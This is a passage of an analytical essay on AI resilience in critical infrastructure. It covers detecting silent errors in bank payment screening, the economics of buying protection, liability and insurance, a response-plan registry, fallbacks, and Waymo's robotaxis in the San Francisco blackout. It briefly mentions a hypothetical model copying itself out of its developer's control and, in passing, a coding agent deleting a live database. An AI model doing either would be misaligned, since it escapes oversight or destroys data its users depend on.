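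Pendleton and colleagues treat AI failures in banking as fairly mild, comparing an unneeded fraud alert with the power cuts or dry pipes that result when AI fails at a utility. Missing a payment that should be stopped can be more serious. Easton reports in *Citi fined £4.7m for UK sanctions breaches involving Russia* that Citibank's London branch processed 970 payments worth £19.7 million in breach of sanctions. An uptime figure would not have revealed these breaches, whatever their cause, because the bank did process the payments.

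Uptime targets can encourage a team to keep a faulty system running, because switching it off for an hour uses up the error budget while an hour of unnoticed mistakes uses none of it. Thurgood's policy is meant to correct this by requiring teams to work on reliability if mislabelled errors hid a missed target. But someone has to find the errors first, and a team that looks harder for them will appear less reliable.

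Both Google and the PRA accept that stopping a service is sometimes better than continuing it. *Embracing Risk* gives the example of an address book service, which can keep running while engineers fix profile pictures that sometimes fail to load, but which Google should take down entirely if users can see each other's private contacts. The PRA says that suspending a service may do less harm than continuing it when a bank cannot trust its data. Under the FCA's *SYSC 15A Operational resilience*, a firm may bring back a reduced service early, but usually only if the benefits outweigh those of waiting for a full repair.

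The PRA also treats a service with insufficient integrity as outside its impact tolerance, even if it is still running. *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023) describes a regulators' test of this kind of failure, in which an imaginary attacker, helped by an insider, changed payment details at two firms so that money went to the wrong accounts. The firms needed clean data before they could safely restart, and rushing to meet the end-of-day deadline could have done more harm than missing it. The Financial Policy Committee changed its tolerance to allow for such cases.

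From 18 March 2027, firms will have to report serious incidents that make customers' data inaccurate, as well as outages. PRA's *Operational resilience* (2026) gives an example that could easily involve AI: an employee uploads the wrong payment file, an automatic check misses the error, and the firm sends money to the wrong people. Firms do not have to report near misses, so the regulator may never hear about a screening system that clears hundreds of bad payments if staff catch them all before the money leaves.

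If wrong answers count as disruption, a bank's tolerance in effect also limits how long an error can go unnoticed. Suppose a bank has a 24-hour tolerance and a fault appears in its screening system on Monday morning, but nobody notices until Thursday. If the disruption began when the fault did, the bank exceeded its limit on Tuesday. A bank that needs ten hours to switch to another method and recheck its payments has only 14 hours to discover the problem.

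Large faults are fairly easy to find in that time. If the AI system starts wrongly clearing one payment in 100, staff who check 300 random cleared payments have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. At five minutes per check, that takes three people about a day. If the system wrongly clears one in 1,000, staff need to check 3,000 payments for the same chance, which would take about 31 people a day. The bank in this example handles about 36,000 payments a day, so this smaller fault would let through about 36 bad payments daily. Staff may also fail to recognise a fraudulent payment they check.

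For less money, the bank could send test payments that look fraudulent through the system every few minutes and raise an alarm if one gets through. It could also track how many payments the system blocks. A drop from 30 an hour to 15 would be suspicious even before anyone knew which payments were fraudulent. Either method could reveal a complete breakdown within an hour or two, but both, like a second AI model, might miss a new type of fraud that nobody had anticipated.

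When a bank can't find errors quickly enough, it can limit how much each one costs. If the AI system may clear payments only up to £1,000 without a person's approval, 36 missed frauds a day can cost at most £36,000, or about £1.1 million if nobody notices for a month. The PRA already allows firms to add a transaction value to their time limit. A cap on value works for silent errors even when nobody knows when the fault began.

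## How much protection is worth buying, and who buys it

Capping the payments that an AI system can clear costs a bank very little, but most protection, such as a standby team, a second provider or another year of testing, costs more. The usual economic rule is to buy protection until the next unit costs more than the loss it avoids. Britain's electricity standard applies this rule to power stations, using the value of lost load. With AI, firms tend to buy too little protection because they count only their own losses. Nobody can estimate the largest losses well enough to apply the rule to them with confidence.

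### Where to stop

Suppose an AI outage costs a delivery company $5 million a day, and outages add up to two days a year, so the company loses $10 million a year. A fallback that costs $3 million a year and removes 60% of the loss would save $6 million, so it is worth buying. Upgrading the fallback for another $3 million a year would remove a further 20% of the original loss. That would save only $2 million, so the upgrade is not worth buying.

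The company has to judge the upgrade separately from the fallback. It comes out $3 million ahead if it buys only the fallback, but only $2 million ahead if it buys both, since together they cost $6 million and save $8 million.

Now suppose each day of outage also costs $5 million to others, such as shops with nothing to sell and customers waiting for medicine. This is an external loss, the part of a failure's cost that falls on people who did not choose to run the system.

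| | Yearly cost | Yearly saving for the company | Yearly saving for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | $3 million | $6 million | $12 million |
| Upgrade | $3 million | $2 million | $4 million |

The upgrade is now worth buying for society as a whole, but the company would still lose $1 million a year by paying for it. Society should also stop buying protection at some point. If a third measure cost another $3 million and removed a further 10% of the loss, it would save society only $2 million, so living with the remaining outages would be better.

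### The case for accepting brittleness

People who would accept more failures can point out that protection has easily overlooked costs. Standby staff could be doing other work. A power line run at two-thirds of its capacity in case another line fails costs as much to build as one run at full capacity. Jackson, in the RAND essay on normal AI accidents, concedes that fallbacks can be less efficient and have "real costs to maintain" alongside the AI. Fallbacks also go out of date. A manual procedure written for this year's AI system may be useless after next year's redesign.

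Delaying adoption can do even more harm than leaving capacity idle. Suppose an AI diagnostic tool would save 500 lives a year but cause 50 deaths a year through its errors, and another year of testing would reduce those deaths to 20 a year. Waiting would mean a net loss of 450 lives in the first year, then save 30 a year. It would take 15 years to make up for the delay, and hospitals would probably have replaced the tool long before then. Faster adoption can also make a society richer, and a richer society can afford more doctors, engineers and emergency stocks for whatever goes wrong.

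This argument is strong when the failures are small and the people who suffer them also get the benefits. It is weaker when there is an easy way to avoid the delay. For example, the hospital could start using the tool now and have doctors check its answers while testing continues.

The argument also assumes that society can add protection later if failures turn out to be worse than expected. Pendleton and colleagues dispute this in the resilience agenda for critical infrastructure that the Carnegie Endowment published on 3 December 2026. They want governments and companies to act before AI is so deeply built into power, water and transport that changing course is too expensive. As a precedent, they cite utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.

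Suppose a water company can build manual controls into a new AI-run plant for $2 million, or add them later for $12 million. Ignoring any losses while it waits, the company should build them now if there is more than a one in six chance that it will eventually need them. If adding them later would cost only $3 million, that chance would have to be above two in three. Pendleton and colleagues' case for urgency is therefore strongest for protection that is hard to add later, such as manual valves or trained operators, and much weaker for something like a spending limit on an AI agent, which a firm can add in an afternoon.

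### Net benefit and the late starter

Governments often defend rapid adoption by comparing AI to a race that the fastest country will win. Jackson argues that the first country to reach advanced AI would only then begin to receive its benefits and to suffer accidents, misuse and disruption. The net benefit each country accumulates over the following years is what counts. A country that starts later but loses less to AI failures could therefore overtake the leader.

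Here is a toy calculation with invented numbers. Two countries each gain 100 a year from AI. The first loses 40 a year to failures and keeps 60. The second starts three years later but loses only 15, so it keeps 85. They draw level after *t* years, when:

60*t* = 85(*t* − 3), so *t* ≈ 10 years

The second country has a very large advantage here, since its losses are less than half the leader's. In Jackson's own illustration, the late starter overtakes with losses only 5% lower, because Jackson assumes that failures cost almost as much as AI earns. If the leader gains 100 a year and loses 95, it keeps 5, while a late starter with 5% lower losses keeps 9.75 and catches up after about six years. But if the leader loses only 40, the same 5% difference lets the late starter keep only 2 more a year than the leader, and catching up takes 93 years.

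Jackson says that the AI incidents so far have been relatively cheap and that most of their costs fell on whoever caused them. If that continues, being slightly better at handling failures won't make much difference. It would matter far more if failures cost more than AI earns. With losses of 102, the leader would get poorer every year it used AI, while a rival with 5% lower losses would still gain about 3.

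The calculation also leaves out two things that favour the leader. The second country has to pay for its protection, and if that costs 25 a year, its advantage disappears. The leader can also invest its early gains. If it earns more than about 12% a year on them, the second country never catches up, even though it gets 85 a year and the leader gets 60.

Someone who favours speed could accept Jackson's measure and still disagree with the conclusion, because the two sides differ mostly on how large the losses will be. Jackson also deliberately sets aside how benefits and losses are divided within a country, though that division strongly affects how much protection anyone buys.

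### Why firms buy too little

The delivery company refuses the upgrade because half of the benefit goes to other people. Expecting a bailout can discourage it from buying even the basic fallback. If the company thinks the government would cover more than half of its losses, it expects to bear less than $5 million a year itself. The fallback would remove 60% of that, saving the company less than $3 million a year, which is less than the fallback costs.

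Governments find it hard to convince companies that they won't help after a failure. In 2025 a cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for weeks, and the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to support the company's suppliers. The guarantee was less generous than a grant, and it may well have protected many small firms that had done nothing wrong. But other large employers could reasonably conclude that they would get help too.

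Some firms also hold back from buying protection because they doubt that their neighbours will protect themselves. Jackson calls this a weakest-link problem and says researchers worried about it after the September 2001 terrorist attacks. Suppose two firms have connected systems. Each year, each firm has a one in ten chance of an AI failure that would cost both firms $20 million each, and a second failure in the same year would do no further damage. Each firm could prevent its own failures for $1.9 million a year.

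Prevention costs each firm $1.9 million a year. If the neighbour has already paid for it, a firm that also pays saves 10% of $20 million, or $2 million, so prevention is worth buying. If the neighbour hasn't paid, the damage sometimes happens anyway, so prevention saves the firm only 9% of $20 million, or $1.8 million, and isn't worth buying. Each firm loses $3.8 million on average when neither pays, so both would prefer that both pay, but each will pay only if it trusts the other to do the same.

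In longer chains of firms, a small shock to the whole economy can cause a large fall in output. Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2022), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, call such networks fragile. They modelled firms that can use several suppliers for each input and can spend money to make each supply relationship more dependable. In their model, networks of intermediate productivity end up fragile when firms make their own choices, even though fragility is always inefficient.

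Some simple mathematics shows how a small shock can do so much damage. Suppose every firm needs two inputs and has two possible suppliers for each. Those suppliers also need two inputs, and so on up a very long chain. Let *x* be the probability that a link between two firms works and *r* the share of firms that can produce. A given supplier delivers with probability *xr*, both suppliers of an input fail with probability (1 − *xr*)², and the firm needs both of its inputs. So:

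*r* = (1 − (1 − *xr*)²)²

If links work 85% of the time, about 86% of firms can produce, but at 84%, shortages spread until none can. A firm that saves a little money by letting its links weaken makes this collapse slightly more likely for every other firm, but has no reason to take that added risk into account.

*Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about stocks of parts and materials. Firms prefer to keep these stocks low, but when a supply chain is close to collapse, a small change in them can have a very large effect. Public spending on stocks, such as reserves of energy or important components, would therefore have the most effect near that point.

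In the model of *Specialization, Complexity & Resilience in Supply Chains* (2025), firms can buy too much protection or too little, depending on which of two effects is larger. A firm gets only part of the value of a supply relationship, which leads it to spend too little on keeping the relationship going. But it also ignores how its efforts affect other firms that are looking for partners, which leads it to spend too much.

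These models all describe ordinary supply chains. An AI service also depends on a chain of suppliers, including an AI developer, a cloud provider and a power company, but the models can't show how close that chain is to a tipping point. They do show that a regulator shouldn't assume that the market has found the right amount of protection, or that more protection is always better.

### A registry of response plans

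The two connected firms could solve their problem if each could see and trust the other's plans. Mengesha argues that AI governance has the same problem on a larger scale and calls it the coordination gap. AI companies have not agreed with cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments on how they would all respond after a failure.

Mengesha gives examples of failures that no one's plans cover. In one, a model copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. In another, a cyberattack also disables the safety procedures of a biology laboratory. In experiments on climate cooperation, players who don't know where the threshold for catastrophe lies stop contributing, even when they understand the stakes and would prefer everyone to cooperate. Mengesha expects AI companies to behave similarly.

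The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan listing what would trigger a response, what they would do, and what money and staff they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans to find gaps and conflicts. It could publish the scenarios while keeping the plans confidential.

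Such a comparison could find problems that no single firm can see. Suppose 20 hospitals use the same AI provider, and each plans to switch to the same second provider if the first one fails. Each plan looks sensible on its own, but if the second provider has room for only six more hospitals, 14 of the plans won't work.

Seeing each other's plans would help the two connected firms, each of which wants to pay for prevention as long as the other does, but it wouldn't help the people who depend on the delivery company. The company could state openly that it had not bought the upgrade and still save $1 million a year. Mengesha therefore adds incentives. Firms with good plans might get lighter regulation or easier access to government contracts, and firms could post bonds that they would lose for failing to act when their own trigger was met.

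The bonds may be the hardest part to arrange. Mengesha acknowledges that companies resist clear triggers because vague ones leave them more freedom, and that false alarms would damage trust in the system. Someone would also have to decide, probably during a crisis, whether a trigger had been met. Mengesha doesn't expect the registry to end free riding, and suggests judging it by whether firms coordinate better than they do now. A trial with a few hospitals and their providers would be a fairly cheap way to test that.

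### Liability and insurance

The most direct way to make a firm count other people's losses is to make it pay for them. In the delivery example, the upgrade would save outsiders $2 million a year. If the company had to compensate them for half of their losses, the upgrade would save it another $1 million a year, just enough to break even. If it had to pay more than half, it would buy the upgrade, and no regulator would need to know what the upgrade was or how much it cost.

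Courts often refuse compensation for the kind of loss an outage causes. In *Spartan Steel v Martin*, an English case from 1972, contractors carelessly cut the electricity cable to a steel factory. The Court of Appeal made them pay £368 for the metal damaged in the furnace and £400 for the profit lost on it, but refused £1,767 for the other batches that the factory couldn't melt without power. The judges worried that a single power cut could otherwise lead to endless claims. The European Union's new product liability law, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI. But it compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not for purely financial losses. Customers can agree on compensation in a contract, but providers usually limit the amount, and people affected indirectly have no contract with them.

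Liability also works poorly for very large losses. If a start-up has $50 million, a failure that does $5 billion of damage costs it no more than one that does $50 million, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger one. One way to cover more of the damage is to require firms to have insurance. An insurer might also encourage protection by charging careful firms less. A discount of just over $1 million a year would persuade the delivery company to buy the upgrade, and both would gain if the discount were smaller than the insurer's saving.

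Insurance depends on customers having their losses at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will very rarely see more than 20, so $200 million is nearly always enough. If all the firms use the same AI provider and lose the money only when it fails, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other one. The average payout is $100 million a year in both cases, but in the second the insurer has to be able to raise 50 times as much money at once.

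Some insurers have limited their exposure to AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A firm whose policy contains such a clause has more reason to be careful, because it will bear its own losses, but the people it harms may be less likely to be paid.

Jackson compares the situation to the aftermath of September 2001, when many feared that insurers would stop covering terrorism. The United States responded in 2002 with a law under which the federal government pays part of the insured losses from a very large attack. A similar arrangement for AI could keep insurance available, but it would also be a bailout agreed in advance. To avoid encouraging carelessness, the government would have to charge for this backing and charge riskier firms more, which would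 require it to estimate the same risks that insurers say they can't price.

### Rules for shared suppliers

If hundreds of banks depend on one technology company, no single bank has much reason to pay for making it safer. Regulators can instead supervise the supplier directly. The EU does this under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to finance since January 2025. In November 2025, the EU's financial regulators named 19 critical technology suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They can inspect these suppliers, fine them for withholding information, and recommend changes, but they can't force a supplier to follow the recommendations. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to stop using that supplier.

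Britain has had similar rules since January 2025. They supplement the impact tolerances that banks set for themselves by requiring critical suppliers to test their resilience and report serious incidents. But they apply only to suppliers that the Treasury designates, and a year after the rules took effect it had not designated any.

Both sets of rules deal with a risk that individual banks would mostly ignore. The strongest penalty is hard to use, because ordering every bank to leave a large cloud provider could cause the disruption that the rules exist to prevent, and the provider knows this. The rules also cover only finance, although hospitals and airlines may use the same provider. The EU's first list included no company that mainly develops AI models, so the regulators could reach the models only through the cloud companies that sell access to them.

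The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants the United States to designate the whole AI industry as critical infrastructure. It argues that existing rules don't manage sector-wide risks and that the industry would benefit from coordination. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) notes that designation would make federal resources available for security, but that choosing a lead agency could be hard because the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy. Designation would make it easier to share warnings and plan together. It would not by itself require an AI company to pay for a backup, so it would help the two connected firms more than it would help the delivery company's customers.

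### Who is paying for resilience now

When protection benefits everyone and no firm will pay for it, a government or a charity can. The largest private promise so far comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation has committed $25 billion to AI resilience and research on curing diseases combined. Woollaston overstates the commitment by reporting that the full $25 billion is for societal resilience. The Foundation has not said how it will divide the money or when it will spend it all.

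The sums the OpenAI Foundation has described in more detail are much smaller. Zaremba mentions more than $130 million in resilience grants that the Foundation was about to finalise, about 0.5% of the $25 billion. The Foundation also expects to invest at least $1 billion in a year, but this is spread across life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes. These are early figures, so the final share for resilience could be much larger.

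The Foundation also uses "resilience" broadly. Its programme has four parts: preventing engineered pandemics, defending critical systems against cyberattacks, making AI models safer, and studying how AI affects young people. Making models safer is really prevention. Zaremba plans to help organisations that can't afford good cyber defences, a kind of protection that markets tend to neglect. But none of the four parts is specifically about keeping hospitals or payments running when an AI service stops.

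The OpenAI Foundation may also have less money when people need it most. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). An AI disaster that caused investors to sell AI shares would reduce the Foundation's wealth just as demand for its help increased. The Foundation could lower this risk by selling some shares early and putting the money in other assets.

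OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced in September 2026, separately commits $1 billion to helping essential services defend themselves, through subsidised access to its own cybersecurity models, training, technical support and partnerships. This could be very useful to a small water company with no security team. But a subsidy on a company's own product may cost the company less than its stated value, and it can leave recipients more dependent on a single AI provider.

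### Who should bear the cost

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes the objection that talk of resilience treats AI as inevitable and shifts responsibility from developers to the people who have to adjust to it. On this view, a developer keeps the profit from releasing an unreliable system, while schools and hospitals pay for the backups. The paper also notes that technology companies have used the word "resilience" in material opposing regulation.

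The objection is right that the people who pay for protection are often not the ones who made it necessary. Leaving protection to users can also be wasteful. Suppose 1,000 pharmacies could each keep a backup for $10,000 a year, or $10 million in total, while their AI provider could prevent the same outages for $3 million. The provider should prevent them, and a law that made it pay for the pharmacies' losses would give it a reason to.

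Users are better placed than developers to prepare for other failures. A developer can't know which of a hospital's tasks are too urgent to wait, and it can't train the hospital's nurses to do them by hand. AI providers could still pay for the preparation. A government could charge them a fee based on how much essential services use their systems, and spend the money on fallbacks. Many countries already make banks pay into the funds that protect their depositors.

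Such a fee would not fully answer the objection, because good fallbacks can also make developers less careful. Suppose a provider has to compensate its customers for losses of $20 million a year, and could halve the number of outages for $6 million. That would save it $10 million in compensation, so it would make the change. If fallbacks already prevented 60% of its customers' losses, the same change would save it only $4 million, so it would not make it. This is the right decision if the provider paid for the fallbacks, because it has then taken all the costs into account. If the public paid for them, taxpayers have in effect subsidised a less reliable product.

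Simons and colleagues respond to the objection by asking what companies that deploy AI agents contribute. A company makes society more vulnerable as its agents spread into important work. It can also help people cope, for example by giving customers tools that quickly show when an agent has gone wrong, and help them adapt by reporting its failures so that others can avoid them. Simons and colleagues turned these ideas into indicators and tried them on Microsoft's public documents. Buyers and regulators could use such indicators to compare companies. But public documents mostly show what a company has promised, so a serious assessment would also have to check what happens when an agent fails.

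### When averages mislead

Nearly all of these calculations rely on an average yearly loss, which is reasonable for ordinary outages but much less reliable when a rare failure could cost thousands of times more than a typical one. Suppose an AI system that manages a power grid causes $10 million of losses in a normal year and, once every 200 years on average, a failure that costs another $20 billion. The true average is $10 million + $20 billion ÷ 200 = $110 million a year. But there is an 86% chance that 30 years of records would contain no such failure. Anyone who used those records would put the average at $10 million and reject a safeguard costing $30 million a year that was well worth buying.

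More careful statistics help only a little. If the large failure happened once every 100 years, the average would be $210 million, and there would still be a 74% chance of 30 years without one. The records can't reliably distinguish between the two cases, even though one justifies spending almost twice as much as the other.

For some kinds of loss, the average yearly cost may have no stable value. Suppose failures that cost $1 million happen once a year, those that cost $10 million once in ten years, those that cost $100 million once a century, and so on. Each size adds $1 million a year to the average, so the total depends on the largest failure someone decides to include. If failures became only five times rarer with each tenfold increase in cost, each size would add twice as much as the one before. The average would then depend mostly on the worst failures, which have the least evidence.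 AI systems have not been in wide use long enough to show which pattern their failures follow.

Mengesha recommends robust decision making, which doesn't require people to agree on the probabilities. Analysts test each possible plan against hundreds of plausible futures to see where it fails badly, then look for a plan that does reasonably well in most futures. A small version for the delivery company uses four futures and counts everyone's losses, at $10 million a day. The table gives the total yearly cost of outages and protection in millions of dollars.

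| Future | No protection | Fallback | Fallback and upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| About five hours of outages a year | 2 | 3.8 | 6.4 |
| Two days of outages | 20 | 11 | 10 |
| 30 days of outages | 300 | 123 | 66 |
| 30 days of outages, and the fallback relies on the same provider | 300 | 303 | 306 |

In every scenario, having both the fallback and the upgrade costs at most $6 million more than the best choice would have. Having only the fallback could cost $57 million more, and having no protection $234 million more. Someone who expects five hours of outages and someone who fears 30 days could therefore agree to buy both. The last row also shows that a fallback that relies on the same provider is worthless in a long outage, which the average would have hidden. The company should therefore make sure its fallback uses a different provider before spending anything on the upgrade.

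The method replaces an argument about probabilities with one about which futures to include. Without the two 30-day futures, the fallback alone would be the safest choice, because it would never cost over $1.8 million more than the best option. If the list included a terrible enough future, almost any protection would look worthwhile. A company that writes its own list has a reason to leave out the futures that are most expensive to prepare for. That is a good reason to have an independent panel write the list, as Mengesha's registry would, and to change the panel's members regularly so that the industry has less chance to influence them.

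## How societies absorb AI failures

A fallback from a different provider helps only if someone notices the failure and has enough people or machines ready to take over. Afterwards, someone has to restore the service, help the people who lost out, and change whatever let the failure do so much harm. Societies have long experience of doing this after fires, storms and power cuts, but much less with AI. One of the best-documented tests so far went badly, when a blackout stranded robotaxis all over San Francisco.

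### From development to impact

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI system to its harmful effects into five stages: the development of a capability, its spread to users, a potentially harmful use, an initial harm, and a wider impact. Measures at the first two stages change the AI or limit who can get it. Adaptation, their term for measures at the last three stages, reduces the harm from a capability that has already spread. It includes avoidance, which makes harmful use less likely; defence, which keeps the use from causing the initial harm; and remedy, which limits the damage afterwards.

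Here is their example of AI-written phishing at each stage, with an arms manufacturer as the target:

| Stage | What happens | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a general-purpose model that writes convincing personal messages | The company trains the model to refuse harmful requests |
| Diffusion | A criminal gets access to the model | The company keeps the model on its own servers and closes the accounts of people who misuse it |
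| Use | The criminal has the model write to each of the manufacturer's employees | Avoidance: the manufacturer hides its staff's contact details, and the police pursue offenders |
| Initial harm | An employee falls for a message, and the criminal gets into confidential files | Defence: software warns staff about suspicious messages, and opening the most sensitive files requires a colleague's approval |
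| Impact | A foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses | Remedy: the manufacturer has planted false documents among the real ones |

*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a shorter introduction to the same ideas, suggests that if the criminal is after money instead, the remedy could be insurance or a compensation scheme.

Several weak measures can add up to a strong one because their effects multiply. Suppose a criminal sends 10,000 messages, 1% of them yield a password, and 5% of the stolen passwords each lead to a theft of $200,000. The expected loss is $1 million. Halving the number of messages, the share that yield a password, and the share of passwords that lead to a theft reduces the loss to $125,000. But AI makes messages cheap to send, and if the criminal responds by sending ten times as many, the loss rises to $1.25 million.

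Some popular measures are also weaker than they sound. Bernardi and colleagues list anti-phishing training as a defence. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month randomised trial of such training, in which more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation received ten simulated phishing campaigns. On average, training reduced the rate at which staff fell for the messages by less than 2 percentage points. Requiring a second person's approval probably protects sensitive files better, because it still works after someone has made a mistake.

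Bernardi and colleagues designed the framework to help people think of measures, and they make no claims about which ones are best. The framework fits misuse better than outages, in which nobody uses the AI harmfully and the initial harm is that work stops. It can still be useful for outages: in a hospital, avoidance would mean keeping AI out of work that can't wait, and defence would mean having a fallback.

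### The cycle of adaptation

Societies need to keep revising their measures because AI and its uses keep changing. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep repeating a three-step cycle. Society identifies and assesses a risk, then finds and compares possible responses, then implements the best ones and measures whether they work. The results feed into the next assessment.

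Road safety is an encouraging precedent. In *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi and colleagues report that road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving all contributed. But cars had already been common for decades, and societies took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after the evidence was widely understood. The paper gives three reasons why adaptation stalls even when experts know what to do. The people who would have to act may not know about the risk or agree on the response, institutions may lack the money or skill, and countries may fail to cooperate. AI could make the problem worse by changing faster than institutions can respond.

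In a staged release, a company gradually gives more people access to a new system, so it has time to find faults before they reach everyone. Suppose a new model has a fault that harms one user in 10,000 each week. Releasing the model to 10 million people at once would harm 1,000 of them in the first week. Releasing it to 1% of them first would harm ten, which may be enough for the company to find the fault. Staged release works only if the company monitors the model, can withdraw it, and is willing to delay the full launch. A small release can also miss failures that happen only at scale. For example, a thousand self-driving cars that sometimes need human help might overwhelm a support team that could handle ten.

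### Detecting and isolating a failure

To detect a failure, an organisation needs a record of what its AI system does, a way for people to complain, and someone whose job is to look at both. It may detect an outage in seconds but take weeks to detect a wrong answer. Bernardi and colleagues point out that AI's part in a harm is often indirect. For example, a victim of phishing usually can't tell whether AI wrote the message, so the police could miss a surge in AI-written fraud even if every victim reported the crime.

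Warnings are also useless if nobody reads them. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because a technician had failed to install new code on one of its eight servers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and its staff generally didn't review them. The software was ordinary trading code, but a company could overlook warnings about an AI agent in the same way.

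Isolation means cutting off the faulty part so the rest can continue. Engineers have to build in the divisions beforehand, and someone needs the authority to cut a part off. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average, so even a quick human decision would have been expensive. An automatic cut-off can act much faster. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to recover.

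Isolation can also mean disabling one function of an AI system while the others keep running. In November 2026 California's motor vehicle regulator barred Waymo's robotaxis from freeways after some had driven through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the United States (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The pause affected five of its 13 operating areas, and the cars could still use ordinary streets.

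A cut-off that is too sensitive causes outages of its own, and one that is hard to reverse prolongs them, as happened with some trains in Britain's 2019 blackout. A cut-off can also measure the wrong thing. For example, a limit on how many payments an AI agent makes in an hour won't stop it from making one very large payment.

### Switching to a fallback

When an AI system fails, its work has to continue some other way. A second AI supplier can take over within seconds if the customer has already connected its systems, copied over its data and reserved enough capacity. People may need hours to take over, and they need the right skills and equipment that can still be operated by hand. Either fallback can also fail if it is vulnerable to the same problem as the main system. An organisation with limited capacity can decide beforehand which work is urgent and let the rest wait.

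In December 2015, attackers took over the computers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. They also damaged equipment that the companies needed to restore power remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, and everyone had power again within about six hours. They could do this because the companies still had manual switches and people who knew how to use them. A company that had removed both to save money would probably have taken much longer.

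Fallbacks can also break without anyone noticing, because nobody uses them on a normal day. A password expires, or the one person who knew the procedure retires. Practice drills reveal such problems. If a fallback breaks at random and staff repair it after each drill, then:

share of time the fallback is broken ≈ breakages per year × years between drills ÷ 2

A fallback that breaks once every five years on average is out of order about 10% of the time with yearly drills, but less than 1% with monthly ones. These figures assume that the drills reveal any fault, which they may not. For example, staff who practise with ten cases on a quiet morning won't find out whether they could handle 500.

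### Robotaxis in a blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. The Voice of San Francisco reports that just over 800 of Waymo's robotaxis entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had 1,593 stoppages. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that these lasted two minutes or more. Many cars must have stopped more than once, although some reports give 1,593 as the number of cars.

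The cars normally treated a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. This mostly worked, and Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car could also ask a remote worker to confirm that its choice was safe. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time too many cars asked at once, and some waited at junctions for an answer. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants for a national fleet of about 3,000 cars.

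This kind of fallback can become overloaded suddenly, as a simple model shows. Suppose all 70 assistants are on duty, each request takes one minute to answer, and a car drives for five minutes between requests. Each car then needs one minute of help in every six, so the assistants can support 420 cars without a queue. With 800 cars, the assistants can answer only 70 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer once every 800/70 ≈ 11.4 minutes, driving for five of those minutes and standing still for the other 6.4. With 400 cars, each stop would last one minute, so doubling the fleet makes stops more than six times as long. If the 800 cars needed help half as often, after every ten minutes of driving, each stop would last about 1.4 minutes.

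These numbers are invented. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, says Waymo declined to disclose how long its disabled cars blocked traffic, so people outside the company can't easily judge how bad the queue was.

The next safeguard, Waymo's hotline for first responders, also failed. The city's emergency department called it 31 times, and one caller waited on hold for 53 minutes. SFCTA reports that Waymo attributed the delays to the same surge in requests, which makes them a common-cause failure. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car without a connection can't request help.

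Crews had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. SFCTA says at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

Fortune (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, called this an "operational management failure", not a software failure. Koopman thinks Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the problems began. Waymo told the city it had kept running so that passengers could finish their trips. It stopped later in the evening, after the power company's estimates of when power would return had proved too optimistic.

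Waymo says the dark traffic lights were the main cause of the gridlock, which is plausible, since human drivers were stuck too. It also reports that its cars have 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries in San Francisco than human drivers. The robotaxis could be safer than human drivers on almost every day of the year and still be a bigger problem in a blackout, because they all depend on the same 70 assistants.

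### Restoring service and compensating losses

To restore a service, an organisation needs clean copies of its data, a safe order for restarting its systems, and people who can access them. Backups often fail when they are needed. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted a live database by mistake, much as the Replit coding agent did later. GitLab then discovered that none of its five backup methods was working reliably. It recovered using a copy that an engineer happened to have made six hours earlier, and the site was down for about 18 hours.

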